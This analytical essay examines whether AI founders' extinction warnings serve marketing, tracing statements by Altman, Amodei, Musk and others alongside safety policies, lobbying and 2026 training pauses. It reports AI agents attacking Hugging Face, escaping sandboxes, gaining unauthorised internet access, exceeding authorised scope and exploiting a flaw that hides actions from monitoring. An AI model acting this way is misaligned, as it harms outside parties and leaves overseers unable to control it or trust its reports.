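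## What the founders say in public, and whether the warnings are marketing

If the founders warn about extinction mainly because it helps their companies, the strength of their warnings should change with what those companies need from investors, recruits and legislators. Altman and Musk have warned in public for more than ten years, long enough to compare what they told different people at different times.

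### Altman's changing tone

In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a February 2015 post, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to appear, but that it was unlikely to kill every human, whereas AI could. The second part, which *Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* reproduces, has a section headed "The need for regulation". A few months later he said, possibly as a joke, that AI would "most likely" lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

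He was still blunt in January 2023, soon after ChatGPT made OpenAI famous, describing the bad case as "lights out for all of us". That May he signed the Statement on AI Risk. But he didn't tell every audience the same thing. *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, contrasts the 2015 post with his 2023 testimony to Congress. By its account, he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects, and left out the threat he had once ranked first. The omission wasn't candid, but it would also be odd if he were using fear of extinction to influence legislation, since lawmakers are the people he would most want to frighten.

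Sam Altman's tone softened from late 2023. That November he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* doesn't mention extinction. In June 2025 he published *The Gentle Singularity*, whose title refers to the point at which AI improves too quickly for people to predict what follows. He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that the result was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be" (AI News, 2025). On a podcast the next month, he said that the future felt uncertain but that he expected people to go on feeling "like the main characters" (Fortune, 2025).

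In October 2025, someone asked Altman whether he still thought superintelligence was the greatest threat to the existence of mankind, and ControlAI records his answer as "Yes." That month, according to the summary in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he also told the economist Tyler Cowen that he worried less about an AI deliberately seizing power than about one that persuades people by accident. The two answers are compatible, because a person can consider one danger the greatest and spend more time worrying about another. In November, OpenAI warned that superintelligent systems could pose catastrophic risks, a statement that Rediff's *OpenAI WARNS Of Superintelligence Risks* (2025) called one of the company's starkest warnings yet.

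Altman's emphasis seems to have changed more than his belief did. If he had become more hopeful in 2024 because chatbots turned out to be fairly well behaved, he would have had little reason to answer "Yes" in 2025. By then he also had to think about investors, lawyers and regulators, who all gave him reasons to sound calm.

Altman was still upbeat in July 2026. Days after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, he said "We're now, like, in the singularity" and promised that society would benefit greatly, as Zahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*. In September he told Axios that the next models would be "sobering for everybody". Four days later he told the same reporter that this was the best time in the world to start a company. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* points out that neither claim is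 false and that OpenAI needs people to believe both.

### Amodei, Musk and Hassabis

Amodei's record begins before he had a company to promote. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) links to a 62-page discussion of strategy between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others, dated 27 October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology. In July 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he saw no reason in principle why an AGI couldn't destroy humanity. He feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could learn to cooperate.

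In July 2023 he predicted that within two or three years, models might be able to do such dangerous things with science, engineering and biology that a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, could be "life or death". In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its model Claude Mythos to the public because it was too good at finding security flaws in software. The timing roughly matches his prediction, though the danger was in cybersecurity, not biology, and Anthropic was judging its own product.

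Amodei's stated odds have hardly moved. He gave 10 to 25 per cent in October 2023, and in September 2025 he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. He defined the bad outcome differently each time, so the figures don't show that his estimate rose. But the amount he wrote about the benefits did change. *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, is a long, hopeful essay about cured diseases and the spread of democracy, in which he explains why he had previously concentrated on risk. *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, returns to the dangers and says that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". By September he was calling on the industry to slow down.

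Musk's warnings have been the most consistent. In October 2014 he said AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and in 2018 he called it "far more dangerous than nukes". He kept warning after he founded xAI. In February 2025 he gave an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome and "only 20% chance of annihilation", and in February 2026 he said it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control" over something vastly more intelligent than people. If he means this, it undermines his reason for building AI, because a careful builder can't do much to make a system safe if nobody can control it.

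Hassabis uses less dramatic language. In October 2023 he compared AI to climate change, saying the world took too long to respond to climate change and must not repeat that delay with AI. In February 2025 he called it "insane" to think there was nothing to worry about. ControlAI's list includes probabilities from Amodei and Musk but none from Hassabis.

Much of this record comes from ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence and chooses quotations that sound alarming. Its entry for Altman includes nothing from 2024, when he was at his most reassuring. Its entry for Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, quotes his warning in December 2023 that even specialised AI "could be very bad for humanity", although he also said that month that such tools were much more likely to save people than to destroy them.

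### Close readings of the founders' essays

Some scholars study how the founders write, which can reveal habits that a list of quotations misses. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares Altman's *The Intelligence Age* with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which appeared within weeks of each other. Barkett finds four rhetorical moves in both, although Altman's essay is about a thousand words long and sounds like prophecy, while Amodei's is at least ten times longer and sounds like science.

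- **Self-exemption** means disclaiming a prophet's authority and then using it. Amodei complains about AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", then forecasts the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan.
- **Teleological naturalization** makes AGI look like the next stage of history, when it is really the result of choices that particular companies and investors made. Altman goes from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to an Intelligence Age, and sums up decades of disputed research in three words: "deep learning worked".
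- **Qualified acknowledgment** admits a problem and then absorbs it into the hopeful story. Altman concedes that AI will change jobs, but adds that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.
- **Implicit indispensability** describes a future that people can't reach without the author's company, while hardly mentioning that it is a company. Neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or investors, and Anthropic comes up only twice in Amodei's.

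The first move fits Amodei better than Altman. Barkett's example from Altman, that AI "will not be an entirely positive story", concedes a risk but doesn't disclaim prophecy. The second also needs a qualification, because when Amodei writes about "where humanity was already headed", he means democracy and the rule of law, and he calls this at least "a statistical tendency", if not inevitable.

Barkett doesn't accuse either man of bad faith, but argues that two rivals with different temperaments and attitudes to risk wrote so similarly because their companies are both building something enormous, with little oversight, and need the public to accept their authority to do so. That is plausible, but two essays can't rule out simpler explanations, such as that Altman and Amodei used to work together and share many beliefs about technology. Hopeful essays by people who don't run AI labs would help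 test the argument. If those essays also present AGI as the next age of history, the habit is common to optimists in general.

Both essays are optimistic, so the study provides little evidence about how the founders warn. Barkett also didn't examine how readers reacted, and claims only that the writers try to establish their authority. At least one of the moves in the study also appears in a warning. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes humanity as entering "a rite of passage", which makes the danger sound like part of growing up. On my Om's *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026) objects to this language of inevitability, and also to the name Mythos, because a myth is a story that people receive without checking it. A product name is weak evidence of anything, but the complaint about inevitability is fair, because readers who think a danger is coming whatever anyone does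 are more likely to ask who should handle it than whether to allow it.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers a theory of why such claims can attract money for so long. Ordinary hype promises something soon, and people become disappointed when it doesn't arrive. *Deep hype* promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so hardly anyone can check the promise now, and investors keep paying. It relies on uncertainty about what AGI is, what it is for, when it will come and what its consequences will be, including whether it threatens humanity's existence. On this view, a warning of extinction can sustain excitement just as a promise of abundance does.

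The paper is theoretical and draws on statements and documents from people in the industry. It helps to explain why vague claims about AGI persist, but it is less convincing about the founders' warnings. A claim that nobody can check yet may still be true, and some of the warnings do include dates, such as the one Amodei gave in July 2023. Belsunces Gonçalves also describes AGI's champions as people who reject democratic regulation, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's 2015 post or Amodei's essays.

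In *Talking existential risk into being*, Westerstrand and colleagues (2024) apply three tests from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas to the extinction argument: whether a claim is true, whether the speaker is sincere, and whether the claim is right by shared norms. They find problems on all three counts, and worry that the argument steers AI towards the economic interests of a few. Sincerity is the hardest of the three to judge from published texts, because a sincere warning and a calculated one can be worded identically.

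### The marketing charge

In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined the word *criti-hype* for criticism that feeds on a technology's hype and adds to it. He was thinking of critics who believe a company's boasts and turn them into warnings. A founder who warns that his own product could kill everyone supplies both the boast and the warning, since the warning assumes the product could become that powerful.

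Serazio (2026), who studies media and advertising at Boston College, makes the strongest case that the warnings are marketing in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He allows that the danger may be real and the fear sincere, but argues that the warnings also help sell AI: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." AI is expensive to build, its business model is still speculative, and Anthropic and OpenAI are both considering stock-market flotations worth as much as a trillion dollars. To justify such valuations, he argues, the companies need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and warning that it could end history makes it sound that powerful.

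The same logic applies to investors and recruits. A start-up investor can lose only the money they put in but might get back a hundred times as much, so they care a great deal about how big the product could become. A researcher choosing between employers may want to work on the most consequential problem in the world. OpenAI's founders seem to have known this, since Brockman privately called the moral high ground their "biggest tool".

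Fortune reported in March 2025 that some academics also saw the companies' claims, and the accompanying warnings, as a strategy to capture attention. One of them, the German computer scientist Kristian Kersting, said that businesses had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". After Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, ITPro's *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call* reported suggestions that the fears were another phase of hype, meant to help Anthropic's stock market listing. Coxon had already written that his warning was "not a marketing stunt".

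Altman has also accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing. He was talking about its handling of Mythos in April 2026, according to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, a Romanian report based on Business Insider's. He compared Anthropic to someone who announces that they have built a bomb, were about to drop it on you, and will sell you a shelter for $100 million. Anthropic had given access to Mythos to 11 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Altman admitted that some safety concerns were legitimate and that very dangerous models would need different kinds of release. He is a competitor and had his own reasons to say this, but fear may help a company that claims to be the careful one more than it helps the industry as a whole, a possibility that general talk of hype overlooks.

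Serazio says that the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". Evidence that the founders are sincere therefore doesn't refute him, but his argument now depends on how the warnings affect audiences, and he offers no evidence that people value AI more after hearing that it might kill them. His own research suggests that ordinary customers hear a different pitch. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials advertised help with organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. If warnings of extinction sold subscriptions, companies would presumably mention extinction in their advertisements, though investors and recruits form their views from other things.

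Altman's timing also counts against the charge that the warnings are marketing. By 2025 OpenAI had raised what Belsunces Gonçalves calls the largest single funding round by a private technology start-up, during the period when Altman was saying least about extinction. Investors evidently didn't need to hear warnings of extinction. They did hear that superintelligence was close, so the technology's power may be what attracts them, whether or not the danger is mentioned. Anthropic's timing fits the charge better, since Amodei's warnings were most urgent as the company prepared to go public. But OpenAI's agents attacked another company that same summer, so someone who was simply worried would also have become more urgent.

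### The argument over "doom marketing"

In June 2026 Amodei answered critics who had called his forecasts marketing. The dispute was mostly about jobs. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had called the idea that AI would wipe out half of all jobs "ridiculous". He said executives who made such claims had a "God complex" and were confusing jobs with tasks, as The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) reports. A radiologist's job, for example, involves more than reading scans, so a machine that reads scans need not put radiologists out of work.

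Amodei told Bloomberg that he had devoted five pages of *The Adolescence of Technology* to that distinction, and that he talked about remedies in every interview. He blamed social media for reducing what he said to three-second clips. "No doom is coming," he said, but people should see the problem ahead of them, and he was as concerned as before. This is a reasonable defence of his views on employment, but it doesn't answer the charge that the extinction warnings are marketing, because a company could publish a careful essay full of remedies and still benefit from the frightening parts.

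That September, Huang told CBS there was "a 0% chance" that the world would end in 2030. He said he couldn't make sense of the people saying otherwise, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) also quotes him as saying that he didn't know what their motives were. He accepted that safety concerns were legitimate, and thought companies should put engineers to work on them instead of scaring people.

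In an earlier podcast, Huang described executives who ask for regulation as "deeply conflicted" because they were "advocating for themselves". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society* notes that his view is not very surprising, since his hardware powers the AI industry. If Amodei's motives are suspect because warnings might raise Anthropic's value, so are Huang's, because a slowdown would probably reduce Nvidia's sales.

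Huang doesn't object to making AI sound powerful. According to Stan (2026), in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*, at the White House that autumn he pressed Amodei about his warnings and led a push to rename AI "super intelligence". It seems a company can advertise the power of AI while denying that it could kill anyone.

### Executives who play the danger down

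Most leaders of other companies that profit from AI play down the risk of extinction. If talking about it were good for business, they should be doing it too.

| Executive | Company | Public statement |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | June 2023: "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast" |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | April 2024: nothing that anyone would build in the next year was "really in the ballpark" of existential risk |
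| Andy Jassy | Amazon | April 2024: the benefits "will astound us all", with no mention of extinction in the letter |
| Tim Cook | Apple | June 2023: asked about extinction, he called for regulation but didn't answer the question |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | November 2023: AI is "no different than how microwaves work" |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | June 2025: "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", but he is optimistic because people would unite against it |

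Most of the leaders who give these warnings run specialised labs, but some work at large companies. Hassabis works inside Google, and Pichai's answer is closer to Amodei's than to Huang's. Musk leads large companies and warns more loudly than anyone. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the Statement on AI Risk, and Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, said in 2025 that people must avoid building systems that can endlessly improve themselves and choose their own purposes.

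Even so, the comparison weakens the claim that the warnings are marketing. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have made enormous sums from the AI boom and employ many people who understand publicity. If frightening the public reliably made AI more valuable, at least some of their chief executives would have noticed. Their behaviour suggests they expect alarm to bring regulation, bad publicity or nervous customers.

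The warnings could still be marketing, because the same message can help one company more than another. Microsoft and Amazon can justify their share prices with products that people already buy. A young lab that loses money has to persuade investors that its future will be unprecedented, and a warning of extinction suggests that it will be. A lab that sells itself as careful also needs its customers to believe that AI is dangerous.

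The difference between the founders and Nadella could also reflect who goes into which business, rather than marketing. In 2010 or 2015, few people would have started a company to build AGI unless they already thought it would be tremendously powerful, and that same belief would have made them more likely to think it could be dangerous. An executive who came to AI through office software or graphics chips didn't need to hold either belief.

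Alexander's more direct reply is that people with nothing to sell give the same warnings. He names Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and researchers who made personal sacrifices to leave the labs. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Alexander slightly overstates his case when he writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, since he also says that Hinton worked at Google until 2023. But Hinton left so that he could warn people, which is the opposite of what you would expect if the warnings were marketing. The third winner of the award, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and isn't worried.

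Independent warnings make it more plausible that the founders sincerely hold their view, but they don't show why a particular founder repeats it at a particular time. Amodei had this fear before Anthropic existed, though a belief he formed sincerely could still have become useful to him later.

### Why motive doesn't settle whether the danger is real

Suppose someone who has heard nothing about the subject puts the chance that advanced AI is seriously dangerous at 10 per cent. Suppose also that an honest expert would warn about it 80 per cent of the time if it were dangerous and 20 per cent if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the expert's warning should raise the listener's estimate to about 31 per cent (0.08 / 0.26).

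A salesman who would warn 80 per cent of the time whether or not the danger is real gives the listener no information, so the estimate stays at 10 per cent. Discovering that a founder warns for money removes a reason to be more worried, but it gives no reason to be less worried than before the warning. The numbers are invented, but the result holds for any others as long as the warning is equally likely either way. Likewise, if Huang would deny the danger whether or not it existed, his "0% chance" should leave the estimate unchanged.

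People who discount the founders' warnings still need arguments about AI to judge the danger. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* frames the question as whether anyone can make an AI that stays friendly after it has surpassed human intelligence, which nobody can answer by studying press releases. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell, but the point doesn't depend on trusting them.

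The founders' motives matter when they claim to be more careful than their rivals, because outsiders can't check most of what that claim depends on. If Altman or Amodei says whatever suits his company, that is almost no evidence about whether AI is dangerous, but it is a good reason not to take his word that he is the right person to build it.

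## What the companies did when warning and building conflicted

A founder can warn about extinction without giving anything up, so a warning alone is weak evidence of sincerity. A *costly signal* is stronger evidence, because people seldom give up money, time or position for a belief they don't hold. Suppose that 30 per cent of founders who sincerely fear AI would delay a profitable model because of that fear, and that 5 per cent of founders who don't fear it would delay one for some other reason. Someone who starts out 50 per cent confident that a founder is sincere should be about 86 per cent confident after a delay. Without a delay, their confidence should fall only to about 42 per cent, because most sincere founders in this invented example also keep building, which the counterfactual argument supports.

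Real delays are harder to interpret, because a company can hold back a model without sharing the founders' fear of extinction. It may be worried about a much smaller danger, or the delay may suit it commercially. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has played down existential risk and opposed an industry-wide slowdown in September 2026. But The Indian Express reports that he also pointed to Meta's own delay of its Muse agent over safety concerns.

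### Promises made in advance

OpenAI promised in its April 2018 Charter to help a careful rival that comes close to building AGI first. Under the Charter, a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival will succeed within two years.

OpenAI could lose nearly everything it has built by keeping this promise, but it has never announced that a rival met the condition. It came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, when the directors who had just fired Altman discussed a merger with Anthropic. They were looking for new leadership rather than acting on the promise, and Altman returned within days.

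OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough to receive the help promised in its Charter. In September 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. By that standard, no rival qualifies. Yet OpenAI made the promise because it feared a late race that would leave no time for precautions, which is roughly what Pachocki was describing.

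In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) moved OpenAI's emphasis to who will hold power in a world with superintelligence. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) contrasts this with the Charter's focus on AGI that benefits everyone. The Decoder points out that Altman offers a choice between power held by a few companies and power spread among users, and leaves out a market of many competing providers. A company that believes it protects people by giving them its own AGI has less reason to hand its work to a competitor.

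In 2019, when Amodei was its research director, OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months because it feared people would use it for deception and spam. It released the model after seeing "no strong evidence of misuse". The delay cost OpenAI little, because it had no commercial product at the time. Keeping the first Claude for research in 2022 probably cost Anthropic far more, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and took most of the market.

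Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was more specific than the Charter. It sorted models into levels by how much harm they could do and listed the protections each level required. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if its protections were no longer sufficient for its models. In May 2025, the company couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make dangerous weapons, so it introduced its stricter protections, including extra security and filtering, without pausing.

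In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to centre on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The risk reports still let outsiders follow changes in Anthropic's assessments. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low", according to NDTV.

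A company that rewrites a promise before it takes effect avoids having to keep the original. Anthropic can defend the change with the counterfactual argument, but outsiders valued the 2023 pledge because it didn't depend on what rivals did. The new condition allows a pause when Anthropic is comfortably ahead but excuses the company from pausing when the race is close. In *Racing to the precipice*, the leader is most tempted to cut corners when the race is close.

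Rivals did adopt similar policies, as the race-to-the-top argument predicts. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, promised at a summit in Seoul to write their own frameworks. By February 2025, Meta had published one and xAI had published a draft. Anthropic was not solely responsible, since the research group now called METR had promoted the idea and the British government had asked labs for such policies before its November 2023 summit.

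Companies also added exceptions to their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI said it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later, Anthropic made pausing development depend on its lead over competitors. Each company's safety policy now depended partly on its rivals' behaviour, though outsiders can't tell whether one change influenced the other.

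### Asking for rules and lobbying over them

A company can also show that it means its warnings by supporting a law that would bind it. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license AI systems above a certain capability level. A month later Billy Perrigo reported in TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that OpenAI had told European officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. OpenAI wanted general-purpose systems kept out of the EU AI Act's high-risk category, which required transparency, traceability and human oversight. The draft that lawmakers then approved no longer treated such systems as inherently high-risk.

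These positions are compatible, because GPT-3 could hardly have caused human extinction and Altman wanted licences for much stronger systems. But the European duties would have applied to products OpenAI was already selling, while Altman's licences would have burdened the company later, if Congress ever created them.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, directly addressed catastrophic risks from AI. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have required their developers to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should be federal, and Google and Meta opposed it too. Musk supported it, although xAI would have had to comply. His position went against his own company's interests more than most did, though he may have liked that OpenAI would have to comply too. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that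 September.

Anthropic asked for amendments to the bill, including the removal of most enforcement before harm had occurred. This was an odd request from a company that fears extinction, because no one would be left to enforce the law afterwards. Anthropic argued that officials didn't yet know enough to prescribe safety measures in advance, which is a fair concern, but the labs don't know enough either. After legislators made many of the changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

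A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI instead asked California to treat companies as compliant if they met federal or European commitments. Anthropic's endorsement was helpful but involved little sacrifice, because the company already published most of what the law requires. Quartz reports that in January 2026 Amodei was still citing SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as early templates for regulation.

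In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on independent assessments, cybersecurity and incident reporting, and argued that voluntary commitments weren't enough. The New York legislator Alex Bores pointed out that week that OpenAI had been trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. He wrote that tech companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists "to do the very opposite". OpenAI could reasonably prefer one national audit to fifty different ones, but Congress had passed no such requirement, so defeating the state proposals would have left companies with no mandatory audits. OpenAI also had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios that this was "the big issue".

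Anthropic had a similar embarrassment in October, when Politico revealed a 37-page draft bill that the company had been pitching to Congress, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on Tech Trenches, a blog hostile to Anthropic. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Critics said these rules included parts of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed.

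An Anthropic policy lead promised within days to revise the wording on state laws. By 30 November Amodei had written that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz strongly agrees. Amodei also took this position publicly in 2025, when he fought an attempt to block state laws without a federal law to replace them. The draft could have been a bargaining offer to legislators who would accept nothing stronger, but Anthropic corrected it only after the text became public.

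### Baptists and bootleggers

Regulatory capture often works through fixed costs. If complying with a rule costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 10 per cent for one earning $200 million. The larger company may therefore benefit from a rule it dislikes.

The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how such rules win support. Baptists argued publicly for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers liked the same laws because they made more money when their legal competitors had to close for the day.

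Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, applied Yandle's account of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His Baptists sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, and his bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups and free, open-source models. He argued that the bootleggers in such alliances often get what they want. He also counted some of the Baptists as bootleggers because they are "paid to be doomers". Andreessen had money at stake too, since his firm invests in companies that AI rules might burden. Yandle treats the two groups as separate, but a founder who fears AI and can afford to comply with the rules belongs to both.

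The charge of regulatory capture is strongest against Amodei's proposals of November 2026. He wants Congress to require government or licensed testing, embedded evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a much stronger model to improve the next one. The rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. But Tech Trenches argues that a lab trying to reach the frontier would bear the same costs as Anthropic with a fraction of the money. UA.News' Chinese-language article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* points out that Amodei would let a regulator decide where the frontier begins, which would determine whether the rules cover start-ups and open-source developers. Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, supports independent evaluation but objects to restrictions that let the leading labs control the frontier. He wrote that protecting a company's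 commercial advantage "is not a 'safety goal'".

The lobbying record is mostly evidence against the theory that AI companies warn of extinction to win heavy rules that keep out smaller rivals. A company with that aim would have welcomed SB 1047, which covered only well-funded developers, but OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI also tried to stay out of Europe's high-risk category and resisted state audits, and Anthropic's draft bill would have set a very high bar for stopping a model. In these cases the companies were trying to limit their own obligations. Weaker rules serve them too, but a company doesn't need to frighten the public to get them, and public fear makes them harder to get.

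UA.News also cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who argues that real capture happens slowly and behind closed doors, and that business loses power over an issue as it becomes politically important. His argument is a good reason to doubt that the labs could control a closely watched law, but it is less reassuring about details that few people follow, such as the definition of a frontier model.

A joint slowdown is harder to separate from self-interest. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that slowing down would help the labs financially, because each new generation costs far more than the last and investors can more easily see a route to profit if spending levels off. Rivals that agree to produce less can also look like a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether coordinated slowing would be legal. In Gan's model of the race, a rule binding every lab removed most of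 the danger. Sincere founders and profit-seeking ones could therefore ask for the same agreement. Asking for it reveals little about a founder's motives, and a lab that slows down alone gives better evidence of them.

### What each act of restraint cost in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, the two leading labs slowed parts of their work and released new models. Anthropic also sold shares to the public.

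| Date | Warning or restraint | Release, restart or financing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | | Anthropic files confidentially for a flotation |
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic each pause part of their training | OpenAI restarts its largest planned run on the 28th |
| 3 September | | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* | |
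| 20 September | OpenAI stops training its most capable models | |
| 22 September | | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 1 October | | OpenAI resumes training |
| 26 October | Anthropic discloses a training delay in its prospectus | The same prospectus offers its shares |
| 9 November | | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
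| 19 November | | Anthropic lists on Nasdaq |
| 30 November | Amodei and OpenAI publish essays calling for limits | |

Anthropic had already made its biggest sacrifice of the year by then, holding Claude Mythos back from February to June, although selected organisations could use it in the meantime. Amodei wrote on X in October that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He is judging his own company, but four months is a long time when the leading American labs are seldom more than a few months apart. Amodei now says that Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its lead "at many points". Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when that sets it back in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

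OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

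OpenAI paused frontier model training again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access before it resumed training.

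OpenAI had good reason to stop, but any firm whose software had broken into another company would need to do something similar, if only for legal reasons, so neither pause is strong evidence that OpenAI's leaders fear extinction. Its repairs are also hard to judge from outside. In a pilot review, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, found several further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, argues that decisions such as how quickly to resume training fall under commitments OpenAI made to state attorneys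 general, and that its non-profit parent must answer for them.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a bigger sacrifice for OpenAI than 11 days without training. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold while its rivals were releasing theirs. It also avoided selling customers an agent that might do things they hadn't asked for, so ordinary caution may be enough to explain the decision.

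Coxon left Anthropic before his equity had vested, according to another NDTV article, and about ten weeks later the company floated at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion. His colleague Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger kept his job, but he took some risk by adding, shortly before the flotation, that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. None of the four men who run the main labs has resigned over the danger he describes.

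Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* quotes him as adding, "He wasn't calling out to us", and saying that Coxon was criticizing an industry moving too fast. But Coxon had named OpenAI and Anthropic and written that "neither company is acting responsibly". In answering Coxon, Amodei called Anthropic the "most responsible player". This is the third premise of the counterfactual argument, and Coxon had resigned because he no longer believed it.

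Four days after the resignation, Amodei wrote that the industry had to improve its models more slowly. He hoped that coordination would allow more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so if the plan worked as intended, Anthropic would lose little by slowing down. Anthropic adopted only one part of the plan on its own, the embedded evaluators. That may also have been a modest step, because according to Tech Trenches, METR had already begun work inside the company a month earlier. METR gave some outside support to Amodei's main worry when it reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that the company's own use of AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

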